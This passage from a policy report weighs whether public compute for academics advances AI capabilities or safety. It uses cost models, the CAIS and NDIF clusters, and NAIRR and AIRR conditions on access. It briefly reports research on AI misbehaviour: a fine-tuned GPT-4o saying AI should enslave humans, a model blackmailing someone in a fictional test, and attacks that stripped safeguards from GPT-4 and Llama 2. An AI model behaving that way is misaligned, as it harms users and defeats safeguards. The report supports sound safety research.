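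In the ten descriptions without spillovers, committing early to a fixed split adds very little risk, because the best split barely depends on how productive safety research is. In the main version, where customers can give up 11.5% of their services, the fixed split leaves the risk at most 0.15 percentage points above the lowest achievable. If customers can give up more, the gap is at most 0.28 points. With spillovers, the gap can reach the 5.9 points mentioned earlier.

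The spillovers themselves add little risk. When customers can use all the compute that research no longer needs at the end, the fixed split puts 50% into capability research and 14.5% into safety. A spillover of 0.2 then speeds up capability research by about 2% compared with the starting split, and raises the risk of catastrophe from 58.05% to 58.68%. A regulator who knew about the spillover could have cut the risk to about 53.2%, and most of that gap comes from doing too little safety research under the fixed split. Because safety work would partly make up for slower capability research, customers would lose less from any delay, so the regulator could move more compute into safety.

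This reasoning depends on a regulator who can take compute away from the lab's capability research. A university funder can't do this, so for the funder a spillover is just extra capability research. At Gan's assumed rate of 0.2, 10,000 GPU-hours of safety work would also advance capabilities as much as 2,000 GPU-hours of capability research. Gan didn't measure this rate, and the true figure surely varies a lot between, say, a study of hidden goals and a new way to train on human preferences. A funder could use different values for different subfields and check whether the decision changes.

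## What safety research gains from academic compute

People who defend academic compute on safety grounds argue mainly that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own systems. A researcher at the non-profit lab Ai2 made this case in Interconnects' *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook*, written after the 2024 American election, when NAIRR looked likely to lose its funding. The article argues that policymakers need to know how leading models work, and that outsiders need resources to test the closed ones. If academics can't keep up, the science of AI will have less to do with the systems people use.

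Outside researchers have already found serious weaknesses in AI companies' models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, lends chips to safety researchers for free. According to its *Compute Cluster* page, users developed the automatic attack described earlier that got past the safeguards on GPT-4 and other chatbots. Others spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2 until it refused less than 1% of harmful requests, a weakness Meta had little reason to publicize.

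Companies also put few people on safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. Compute that a lab uses for safety can't serve customers or advance the frontier, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out. Companies have especially little incentive to study some topics. For example, a company that never releases its models has no commercial reason to find out how to make open models resist tampering. If no company is looking for a safety finding, an academic may publish it years before anyone else would have discovered it, and all of that time counts toward *b*.

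Safety claims from academics need checking too, and Chen and colleagues note that experiments are getting harder to reproduce as they use more compute. In 2024, CAIS announced safeguards for open models that it said attackers couldn't remove even by retraining the model. Other researchers later found that the safeguards held up poorly against retraining and damaged the model's other abilities. Without those replications, a developer might have relied on the safeguards.

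Finally, compute helps train researchers. Seven researchers used the CAIS cluster for a 2023 paper showing that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A". Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later co-wrote an alignment study at OpenAI, and Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute in between. But Korbak was publishing on safety before using the cluster, so the free compute probably contributed little to that career.

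### What free clusters have produced

The CAIS cluster, which opened in February 2023, has 256 A100s, Nvidia chips from 2020 that are roughly a third as fast as H100s. By November 2023 it had about 200 users, who had produced 32 papers from 63 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety (2023). A year later, the Center for AI Safety (2024) counted around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from 2024, with over 4,000 citations in total.

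If all 256 chips ran continuously in 2024, they provided about 2.2 million GPU-hours, or 29,000 per paper. The per-paper figure is equivalent to about 10,000 hours on an H100, the size of an entry-level British grant. A paper with the average number of GPUs in Hao and colleagues' study would use about 136,000 GPU-hours if those GPUs ran throughout a typical project. The comparison is crude because real projects leave chips idle and some CAIS users also had other machines, but it fits the earlier assumption that safety papers need less compute than others.

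In a CAIS survey, 70% of the labs that replied said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had sped up their work a lot. But labs that depend on free chips have a reason to praise them, and CAIS doesn't say how many replied.

Even this cluster's output was not all safety research. The papers listed on its page include VisualWebArena, a benchmark of how well AI agents carry out tasks on websites, which is closer to capability research. Still, a far larger share of the cluster's compute goes to safety researchers than in a general programme. If 6% of a general programme's AI research compute went to safety, as guessed earlier, the programme would need over 4,000 A100s for AI research to provide as much for safety as these 256.

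The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the facility at Northeastern University for examining large models, has even less hardware. NDIF's website lists eight H200s, which have more memory than H100s, and 24 older A40s. It uses these to offer models as large as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1.

NDIF can do this because its users share models that are already loaded. At the usual 16-bit precision, the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama take up about 810 gigabytes. A typical academic group's four H100s have 320 gigabytes in total, too little to load the model. An NDIF user writes an experiment on a laptop with a library called NNsight, which sends it to the machine that holds the model. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that a task may run for only a fraction of a second before the next user's begins. Users can read and change every step of the model's internal computation, whereas ChatGPT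 and Claude show them only the finished answer.

NDIF reports over 110 papers, but that total includes papers by people who ran NNsight on their own machines. A separate list of research that used NDIF has 32 papers, which works out to one per GPU. Some of these are cognitive science, such as work on how models represent the same concept in different languages, so not all 32 are safety papers. Still, NDIF shows that a small public purchase can make possible experiments that hundreds of separate four-GPU groups couldn't do.

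### What labs did with three recent results

Three results from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether frontier model developers use safety findings, which paper counts don't show. Non-profits led all three projects, with university researchers among the authors, so the results are evidence about public-interest research more than about universities alone.

#### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. When they then asked it a set of chosen questions about other things, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to those questions. The effect disappeared when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class, so the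 model seemed to be learning something about its own character and not just a bad coding habit.

OpenAI followed this up within four months. Its researchers found a pattern of internal activity that controlled the effect, and showed that retraining on a few hundred good examples could mostly reverse it. OpenAI has since used the original datasets to test new training methods. This work probably came sooner than it would have if OpenAI had needed to find the problem itself. But the original study's main experiments used OpenAI's commercial retraining service, so they depended more on access to a company's model than on academic chips.

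#### Filtering dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether an open model would be harder to misuse if it were trained without text about dangerous biology. A simple program flagged every training document with at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. In one version, a small language model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

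The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, and about as well on other tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing material, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. However, they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. An attacker who both retrained a model and put relevant documents in the prompt could beat every defence the team tried.

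It is hard to show that the study changed what labs do. OpenAI released its gpt-oss open models in the same month and said it had already filtered dangerous material from their training data. The study's main contribution was probably public evidence of how well filtering works, along with models others could reuse.

#### Training on stories about good AI

One group that reused them was led by Geodesic Research, a Cambridge non-profit, and worked partly on Isambard-AI's chips in Bristol. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI that misbehaves. They used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline and trained three more like it. For one, they removed most text about AI from the training data. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, about AI systems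 in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with a choice between a good action and a tempting bad one. The baseline chose the bad action 45% of the time, the model trained without text about AI 31%, the model trained on text about bad AI 51%, and the model trained on text about good AI 9%. On 1,503 questions for which nobody had written matching documents, this last model's rate fell from 40% to 6%. After ordinary chat training and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% for the baseline and 9% for the model trained on text about good AI.

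Each full training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, equal to two entry-level British grants, so reusing the baseline saved the team about that much. This is one of the better examples of public compute supporting a safety experiment that was impractical on four GPUs, because a single run would have taken them almost seven months.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes OpenAI's test of the idea on a model about the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, another on as many about bad AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. On the original scenarios, the copies still came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chats, both sets of documents helped about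 equally, and when the models worked as agents, there was no overall difference. OpenAI described these as early negative results and said that other documents, or more of them, might work better.

Anthropic had more success with a similar method. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI behaving admirably. This cut the rate at which a model blackmailed someone in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning. The two labs' results may differ because Anthropic used different documents and because its reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. Anthropic has applied techniques from the study to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

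Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about two months before *Alignment Pretraining* appeared, so this isn't a case of a company taking up academic work. The post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* traces the idea back to a 2023 paper on putting human preferences into pretraining. That paper's first author, Korbak, was then a doctoral student at the University of Sussex and later led OpenAI's test. Another of its authors, Samuel Bowman, who also held a position at New York University, helped write *Teaching Claude Why*. These connections suggest that the 2023 paper may have influenced the later work, but they don't prove that Anthropic would have been slower without it.

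In one of the three cases, outside work clearly changed what a frontier lab studied. In another, a lab tested the result, but a competitor was already using a similar method.

### Whether small models are good enough

OpenAI's test is a reason to be cautious about the models academics usually study. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were far behind the frontier and too weak to be tested realistically as agents. The problem is widespread in interpretability research. *NDIF*, a poster from Northeastern, reports a survey of 184 studies that found a 40% performance gap on MMLU between the models researchers usually analyse and frontier systems.

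Some failures might appear only in stronger models. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that alignment pretraining could lead a model that understands its own situation well to mistrust its creators. Researchers could not test this on a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

More compute would partly overcome the limits of small experiments. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the best open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so with enough chips, outside researchers could repeat a promising experiment on a model much closer to the frontier. Small studies also help researchers decide what to test next. OpenAI was able to check the Geodesic result with a few hundred million tokens of training because the Geodesic team had published its documents and questions.

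Many capability findings also fail to hold at larger scales, but a lab has an obvious reason to pay for the large test when a method might make its models cheaper or better. For safety findings, funders may have to pay for that test, and a programme that offers only small grants will produce many findings that are never tested at a larger scale.

### Whether chips are what's missing

If safety researchers mostly lack staff or access to company models, extra chips won't do much for *b*. In the 2022 survey by Gelles and colleagues, researchers rated talent as more important than compute. Plenty of safety work also needs little compute. All the experiments in *ThinkSafe* (2026), a way of training reasoning models to behave safely, ran on two H100s. Allen and Taufer ask whether researchers at less wealthy institutions would know how to use national machines.

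Model access is a harder limit than compute. Only Anthropic could run the experiments on Claude's training, and nobody outside a lab can check the reasoning of its newest internal model unless the lab agrees. Even METR could examine Anthropic's research only with Anthropic's cooperation.

Chips, people and access partly substitute for each other. A shared machine running a strong open model gives outsiders full access to that model, even if it isn't the one they most want to examine. NDIF provides engineers and training as well as GPUs, and the UK Alignment Project offers researchers money alongside compute. The CAIS survey suggests that a lack of chips held back groups that already had a safety project in mind. Compute therefore seems most valuable to established safety groups that have outgrown their own machines. Giving chips to a university with no such group would probably do little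 for safety at first.

### Why labs adopt capability methods more readily

Labs keep the savings from faster training methods, which helps explain why companies took up DPO so quickly. When they adopt a safety method, they pay for it, but most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

Suppose a method costs a lab *c* and reduces the expected harm to the world by *h*, and that the lab would bear a fraction *s* of the harm. A lab that considers only its own costs will adopt the method if

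*sh* > *c*,

although the world would be better off whenever *h* > *c*. If a method costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, a lab that would bear 5% of the harm gains $5 million by adopting it and turns it down. A capability method that costs the same and saves the lab $15 million gets adopted.

Safety methods don't always reduce a model's other abilities by much. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the added documents lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points, from a baseline of 49%. A lab in a close race would care about that, though the team thought a better mix of documents could reduce the loss. Filtering out dangerous biology did not measurably reduce other abilities. Anthropic found that 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of training on situations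 like the test. As Tice and colleagues argue, labs are more likely to use safety methods that fit into their existing training and barely reduce performance.

Some safety work also earns back its cost. Customers don't want an assistant that lies or blackmails people, so *s* is fairly high for problems that show up in ordinary use. It is much lower for rare catastrophes and for failures that nobody could trace back to the lab. Academic compute therefore does the most good on problems that labs neglect, but labs also have the least reason to use the results of that research.

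Uptake can determine the sign of *a* − *b* even when output is equal. Suppose a programme produces enough capability research to bring a dangerous capability forward by one month, and enough safety research to bring the safeguard forward by one month, if labs use all of it. If labs use only 60% of the capability research and 20% of the safety research, the capability arrives about 0.6 months sooner (*a*) and the safeguard about 0.2 months sooner (*b*), so the period of exposure grows by about 12 days.

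Part of this effect cancels out in the proportional test. If labs ignore most safety research, whatever its source, the grant's contribution and the existing stock, *S*, shrink by the same factor. Only an extra disadvantage for academic work still affects the result. Suppose labs use academic safety findings 40% as often as the average safety finding, which includes their own, and academic capability findings 60% as often as the average capability finding. Then *k* is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 5% to 7.3%. A grant with a 6% safety share would pass before this correction and fail after it. Nobody has measured these rates, so the example shows only how sensitive the result is to them.

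The number of labs also matters, because a dangerous capability can arrive once any one lab uses a new method, but a safeguard may have to be in place at every lab that could cause a disaster. If four labs each have a 70% chance of adopting a method and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is over 99%, while the chance that all four do is 24%. This comparison is pessimistic, because labs copy each other and a safeguard at three of the four would still remove much of the danger.

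A neglected safety method can still become useful years later, when an accident or a new law makes labs want it, whereas a capability method makes little further difference after the point when someone else would have found it. People outside labs also use safety research. The American and British AI safety institutes, for example, used HarmBench, a set of tests developed by CAIS and university researchers, to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. Regulators can likewise use a good test even if the company wouldn't have chosen it.

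## Whether conditions on access change the balance

A funder can decide who gets its chips and on what terms, though it can't make a lab use a safety method. Without conditions, about 6% of a general programme's AI research compute would probably go to safety. That is close to the threshold in the proportional test, so a small error in the estimate could change the result. Granting compute only for certain research aims or on certain terms (conditional access) could raise the share. The American programme, NAIRR, began with a mild condition of this kind and relaxed it within about four months.

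### Calls limited to safety topics

A programme can limit a round of applications to safety projects or give them priority for computing time. NAIRR's planners had safety in mind from the start. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) set four goals: more innovation, more diverse talent, more research capacity and more trustworthy AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then directed NSF to start the pilot.

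The NAIRR Pilot's first call, open until 1 March 2024 according to Dillon (2024), emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its five examples of suitable aims were testing and verifying AI systems, making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias, making them more interpretable and private, protecting them against attacks, and finding ways to assure that they obey safety guarantees. Fit with the theme was the first review criterion listed, and projects on other subjects had lower priority for computing time.

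DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions work on privacy and the safety and security of language models, but also on mapping damaged permafrost from satellite images, a foundation model for aquatic science, and identifying crop pests. So even a call that put safety first gave some computing time to applied science, perhaps because too few strong safety projects applied.

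The next call opened on 6 May 2024, the day DOE announced the winners. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists safety, reliability, security and privacy together as one of the call's five subject areas, alongside health, infrastructure, manufacturing and the environment. Applicants could also choose from eight broader themes, such as building open foundation models for particular uses. NSF now gives NAIRR four goals: faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, more capacity, and better interpretability, security and trust. These goals don't give safety projects a preference like the one in the first call.

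A themed call can also change when safety groups apply without changing how much safety research they do. A group that would have applied to the open call in May can apply to the themed call in January instead, and the open call then gets one fewer safety project. The NAIRR call was also small, and even if all 35 projects had been safety research, they would be less than 6% of the research projects NAIRR has supported.

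### A reserved share

A programme can instead reserve a fraction of its compute for safety projects. No large public programme seems to have adopted a fixed percentage, although an American bill came fairly close. U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), which would put NAIRR into law, originally required NAIRR's managers to give "a significant percentage" of each year's compute to projects whose main subject was privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation, trustworthiness, or another topic that showed the project to be in the public interest.

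Almost any medical or environmental project would have qualified under the last option, and "significant" could mean 5% or 50%. But the bill also required NAIRR's managers to review applications on safety grounds and to audit the research, so a determined manager could have made the clause effective.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) replaced the bill's entire text. Under the new text, NAIRR's purposes are to advance AI research and research that uses AI, develop workforce skills, and expand research capacity. The text does not reserve a share for safety projects, give them priority, or require safety audits of research. Safety remains only as a topic in training for new users and as one of several concerns for NSF to check when it reviews the computers, data and models that NAIRR offers.

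The House Science Committee described the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes", which is misleading when it comes to safety research. The committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June, and LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed no further action as of early September. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In the best-known proposal for a specific share, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use (*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024). They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety at the time.

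The figure of a third is a judgment about priorities rather than a calculated result. Bengio and colleagues describe it as comparable to what these organisations spend on capabilities. Their list of problems is also broader than most definitions of safety research, and includes bias and defences against AI-enabled attacks. Most importantly for a compute programme, the third is a share of money rather than of compute. They say that nobody can solve these problems just by using more computing power to train bigger models, so spending a third of the budget on them might well take less than a third of the chips.

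OpenAI's experience shows how much the wording of a reserve matters. As Gan notes, in 2023 the company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, with fourfold growth in both 2024 and 2025, 20% of its 2023 compute would have been only about 1% of its compute by the end of 2025. AIRR, the British programme, is due to grow twentyfold, so a fixed number of reserved chips would become a smaller share of its compute too. Reserving a percentage of each year's hours, as in the original American bill, keeps the share constant.

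### Extra points in review

Reviewers can also give safety projects a higher score or use safety to break ties. The 2025 version of the bill included a preference like this, under which managers would give priority to safety and the other listed topics whenever demand for compute exceeded supply.

The number of safety applications limits how much compute safety projects can gain from priority. Suppose 6% of applicants propose safety projects, all projects are the same size, and the programme accepts half of them. Even if every safety project is accepted, safety gets only 12% of the compute (6% divided by the 50% acceptance rate). If the programme has room for every good application, as AIRR did during its official evaluation, priority has no effect on who gets compute. Priority can do more only if it leads more safety researchers to apply.

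### A separate pool for safety

A funder can keep safety compute separate from the general programme. CAIS does this with its free cluster, and Nvidia's British pledge would do it on a larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does something similar through the Alignment Project, which funds only alignment research and provides both money and cloud computing. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that contributes to the project, says Amazon's cloud credits are worth up to £5 million.

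The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project's funding has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI.

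Donors to a general programme can also earmark their contributions for particular research. OpenAI offered NAIRR up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. That is much less than the $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft or the $30 million in support from Nvidia. NSF does not describe either of those as limited to safety. Anthropic offered access to Claude to ten researchers working on climate change.

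A separate pool of compute for safety research lets people who know the field choose the projects, and it reaches groups that already specialise in safety. But the chips may sit idle when those groups don't need them, whereas someone else could use the time on a shared machine.

### Limits on project size

AIRR already limits project size, but to ration a scarce machine and not to slow capability research. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes three access routes:

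| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers from universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed in January 2026) | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |

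Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. The guidance sets no safety criterion, and Gateway applicants may use their compute time to test new algorithms, which is often capability research.

A size limit meant to hold back capabilities would probably fail to do so. A limit of 10,000 GPU-hours, on H100s running at 40% of full speed, would have allowed the published experiments for six of the seven academic innovations in Barnett's catalogue, including FlashAttention. It would have ruled out the full training runs in *Alignment Pretraining*, the safety study that used Isambard-AI, because each took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

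Limits may have more effect in the future, because Barnett expects the median innovation to need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A limit only on training new models would spare most interpretability work, which studies existing models, but it would need an exception for safety studies that train models from scratch.

### Limits on publication

Labs can copy university methods because universities publish them, so a ban on publishing certain results would reduce *a*, the number of months by which a programme brings a dangerous capability forward. No public AI compute programme seems to have such a ban. NAIRR's first call required all project results to be "open and publishable". The Task Force recommended checks for "safe outputs", but it took the phrase from a framework for handling sensitive data, where it means not revealing confidential information.

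A broad ban on publication would be hard to maintain. Students need publications to get jobs, another group may publish the same method a few months later, and a lab can still hire the inventor. Secrecy would also make safety claims harder to check, and outside replications have exposed weak safeguards that their developers thought were strong.

A narrow rule could be more useful. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw and give it time to fix the problem before publishing. A compute programme could ask the same of people who find new ways to get past a model's safeguards. That would prevent some misuse but hardly affect the ordinary efficiency papers that make up most of *a*.

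### When reserved hours replace other safety work

A group given compute hours reserved for safety research can use them for safety work it would have done anyway, then use its own chips for something else. The same can happen with any grant. The programme's records may therefore overstate how much safety research the reserve adds.

Let *m*₀ be safety's share of the programme's AI research compute without a condition, *r* the reserved share, and *f* the fraction of the added safety hours that substitution cancels out. Then

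net safety share = *m*₀ + (*r* − *m*₀)(1 − *f*).

The reserve nominally adds *r* − *m*₀ to safety's share, but only a fraction 1 − *f* of that is new. If *m*₀ is 8.3%, safety's share of the 2026 conference papers, and the programme reserves 30%, the nominal increase is 21.7 percentage points. If *f* is 50%, only 10.85 of those points are new safety research, and the net share is about 19%. The last column of the table instead uses 6% for *m*₀, the earlier best guess for compute.

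| Fraction substituted, *f* | Net share if *m*₀ is 8.3% | Net share if *m*₀ is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 25% | 24.6% | 24.0% |
| 50% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| 75% | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 8.3% | 6.0% |

(The formula applies only when *r* is larger than *m*₀. A 5% reserve in a programme that would have spent 8.3% on safety anyway does nothing.)

A net share of 19% is nearly four times the 5% threshold in the earlier example and above the 9% to 17% that a grant would need on MATS's estimate. A reserve can therefore lose half its effect and still turn a marginal programme into one that passes comfortably, though the programme would fail the absolute measure. With half the added hours substituted, the programme would have to reserve about 92% of its AI research compute to raise the net share to 50%.

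Nobody has measured *f*, which depends both on the fraction of reserved projects that would have happened anyway and on what people do with the chips they free up. Suppose 80% of the added hours go to work that groups had already planned. If the groups specialise in safety and use 70% of the freed time for more safety research, *f* is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, and the net share is 24.8%. If they are general machine learning groups that use only 10% of the freed time for safety, *f* is 72% and the net share is 14.4%. This difference is a strong reason to favour specialist groups. Substitution also seems limited among them, because most of the labs that replied to the CAIS survey said they couldn't have done the same project without the free cluster.

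The effect of a reserve also depends on which research it displaces. Suppose a programme gives 50% of its compute to applied science, 47% to capabilities and 3% to safety, and then reserves 30% of all its compute for safety. If the extra compute for safety comes entirely from capability projects, safety rises to 60% of the AI research, before any substitution. If it comes entirely from applied science, safety rises to only 39%, and the programme does as much capability research as before while supporting fewer researchers working on subjects such as crops and cancer. A funder who wants to shift the balance should take the reserved compute from the AI research budget.

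### Relabelling

Reserving compute for safety research rewards people for giving their work that label, and monitoring the chips won't show whether the label is accurate. Cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, as Gan notes, but the same training run can serve safety or capabilities research.

Loosely worded conditions make it easy to relabel capabilities work as safety work. Under NAIRR's first call, improving a model's accuracy and reliability while controlling bias was a suitable aim. Applicants could make many ordinary machine learning projects fit that description by adding a paragraph about bias.

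Safety research proposed by honest applicants can also advance capabilities. One Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing an optimiser with more predictable behaviour. If it works, developers could find it easier to steer models towards safer outcomes. The team will also test whether changing the attention part of a Transformer speeds up training and improves performance, which labs would want regardless of safety. The project is plainly aimed at safety, but it could also advance capabilities a lot.

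If a fraction *g* of the new safety hours turns out not to be safety research, the formula becomes

net safety share = *m*₀ + (*r* − *m*₀)(1 − *f*)(1 − *g*).

In the earlier example, a *g* of 30% lowers the net share from 19% to 16%. This assumes the funder uses the same strict definition for *m*₀, which would lower it further.

It helps to define the reserve by the harm a project would prevent. AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the Alignment Project to two problems: how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Applicants have to explain how their work would help with one of these, which is harder than adding the word "trustworthy" to a proposal. But a definition this narrow excludes some useful safety research, such as work on deliberate misuse of AI by people.

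### A shortage of good proposals

A large reserve could also run out of good projects. If half of Isambard-AI's time went to AI research, reserving 30% of that half would set aside about 820 chips. That is nearly ten times the computing power of the CAIS cluster, which served around 350 researchers. If AIRR grew twentyfold under the same rule, the reserve would have almost 200 times the cluster's computing power. The safety field would have to grow very quickly to use that much compute on the kind of projects it does now.

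The Alignment Project's 800 applications suggest plenty of interest but are weaker evidence of demand for chips. AISI turned down about seven in eight at the first stage. The successful projects cover fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics, and many need little computing. One team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. That team would probably benefit less from 10,000 GPU-hours than from funding for another researcher.

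Larger projects could use some of the spare compute. A reserve of 820 chips could do about 360 full training runs a year like those in *Alignment Pretraining*, at 20,000 GPU-hours each. Academics could also use the chips to repeat promising safety results on much larger models, which few can afford to do now. So the reserve might work best if it gave fewer, bigger grants than the rest of the programme.

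Funders can improve proposals as well as choose among them. The timetable in AISI's *The Alignment Project* gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to develop their full application with a research sponsor. A compute programme could sensibly look for projects among the 41 shortlisted teams that were not funded.

If good proposals still run short, the funder should shrink the reserve, because a poor safety project uses chips that could have gone to medicine or climate science. It would be safer to start at perhaps 10% to 15% of AI research compute and raise the share each year as long as the quality of funded projects doesn't fall. On the same assumptions as before, though, a 15% reserve gives a net share of only 11.7% if half the added hours are substituted.

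### Objections to conditions

Some academics will object that funders shouldn't choose their topics. A reserve does influence what people study. A group with its own cluster can ignore the condition, but a group with four GPUs and no cloud budget may have to change its plans. However, public programmes already choose topics. AIRR's large calls, for example, favour fields such as materials and fusion. A 30% safety reserve would also leave the other 70% of AI research compute open to any subject. Limits on publication threaten academic freedom more and would do little for safety, so most programmes should avoid them.

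Political steering is a better objection, because those who set conditions on access can also change them. ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* notes that President Trump revoked the order behind the NAIRR pilot, though the pilot kept running. The emphasis on safety had already weakened in May 2024, under the administration that introduced it. The House committee then removed the safety clauses from the bill by voice vote. A future government could also broaden the definition of "safety" to include whatever it dislikes about chatbots.

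Governments already use these programmes to support growth and national security, so leaving out conditions wouldn't keep politics out. A percentage and a definition written into law would be harder to change quietly than the wording of a call. Having several funders also helps. The Alignment Project has support from the British, Canadian and Australian governments and from charities, so no single election is likely to end it. But OpenAI provides about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contribute, so the fund depends partly on companies that researchers may need to criticise.

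Checking conditions also costs money. Suppose a GPU-hour is worth £2, and three reviewers at £500 a day each spend a day on every application. An entry-level grant is worth £20,000, so reviewing one application costs 7.5% of its value. If one application in 13 succeeds, as in the Alignment Project, the reviews for each grant awarded cost nearly as much as the grant. For the largest British award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, reviews at the same success rate would cost less than 1% of the award's value.

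Small grants therefore need a short form and occasional spot checks, with full expert review only for large grants. Bengio and colleagues similarly asked regulators to spare low-risk academic research undue bureaucracy. NAIRR's first call limited the description to three pages. The NAIRR Task Force also budgeted $5 million a year for outside evaluation, about 1% of its proposed total, which could have paid for a serious check on how groups used their compute.

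### Signs that a condition is failing

A funder can detect most of these problems with a few extra questions. NAIRR's first call already required a final report and short updates after one and three months. Grantees could also be asked to state in those reports how they used their other chips before and during the grant.

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| A group wins reserved hours, but safety's share of its total compute, including its own chips, stays the same | Substitution |
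| Safety applications to the open calls fall by about as much as applications to the safety call rise | Substitution between calls |
| Applicants resubmit old projects with new titles and abstracts but the same experiments | Relabelling |
| Independent readers who see only the finished papers count far fewer as safety research than the programme does | Relabelling |
| Papers report large gains on general benchmarks, and their safety results are no better than those gains would predict | Large spillovers into capabilities |
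| Reserved projects win with much lower review scores than other projects | Too few good proposals |
| Groups leave a large part of the reserved hours unused | Too few good proposals, or too few staff to run the experiments |
| The reserve funds only projects that would have won in the open competition | A reserve too small to matter |

A single sign can have an innocent explanation. A group may leave hours unused because a student fell ill, and safety projects may score badly because the reviewers know little about safety. The funder should record a baseline before the condition starts and compare several rounds. It should also decide in advance what to do with reserved hours that nobody uses. Giving them to applied science would do more good than leaving the chips idle, and wouldn't tempt managers to fill the reserve with capability research labelled as safety work.

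## A worked estimate for one public compute programme

Suppose a government buys 5,000 H100-class chips for university researchers, about as many as Isambard-AI has, and wants to know whether the purchase favours capabilities or safety. Most of the numbers it needs are guesses, but working through the estimate shows which ones affect the answer. Under one reasonable set of guesses, the programme clearly fails the absolute measure, narrowly fails the proportional measure and narrowly passes the timing measure.

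### How the world divides its research

The threshold in the proportional test is safety's share of AI research worldwide, which nobody has measured. The closest figure is from Anthropic, where safety work used 6% of research compute in one week. AI-driven research and development used 12% that week, according to EconoTimes.

Safety's share of compute isn't quite the same as its share of research effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. If a typical safety project used two-thirds as much compute as a typical capability project, safety projects using 6% of the compute would make up nearly 9% of all projects.

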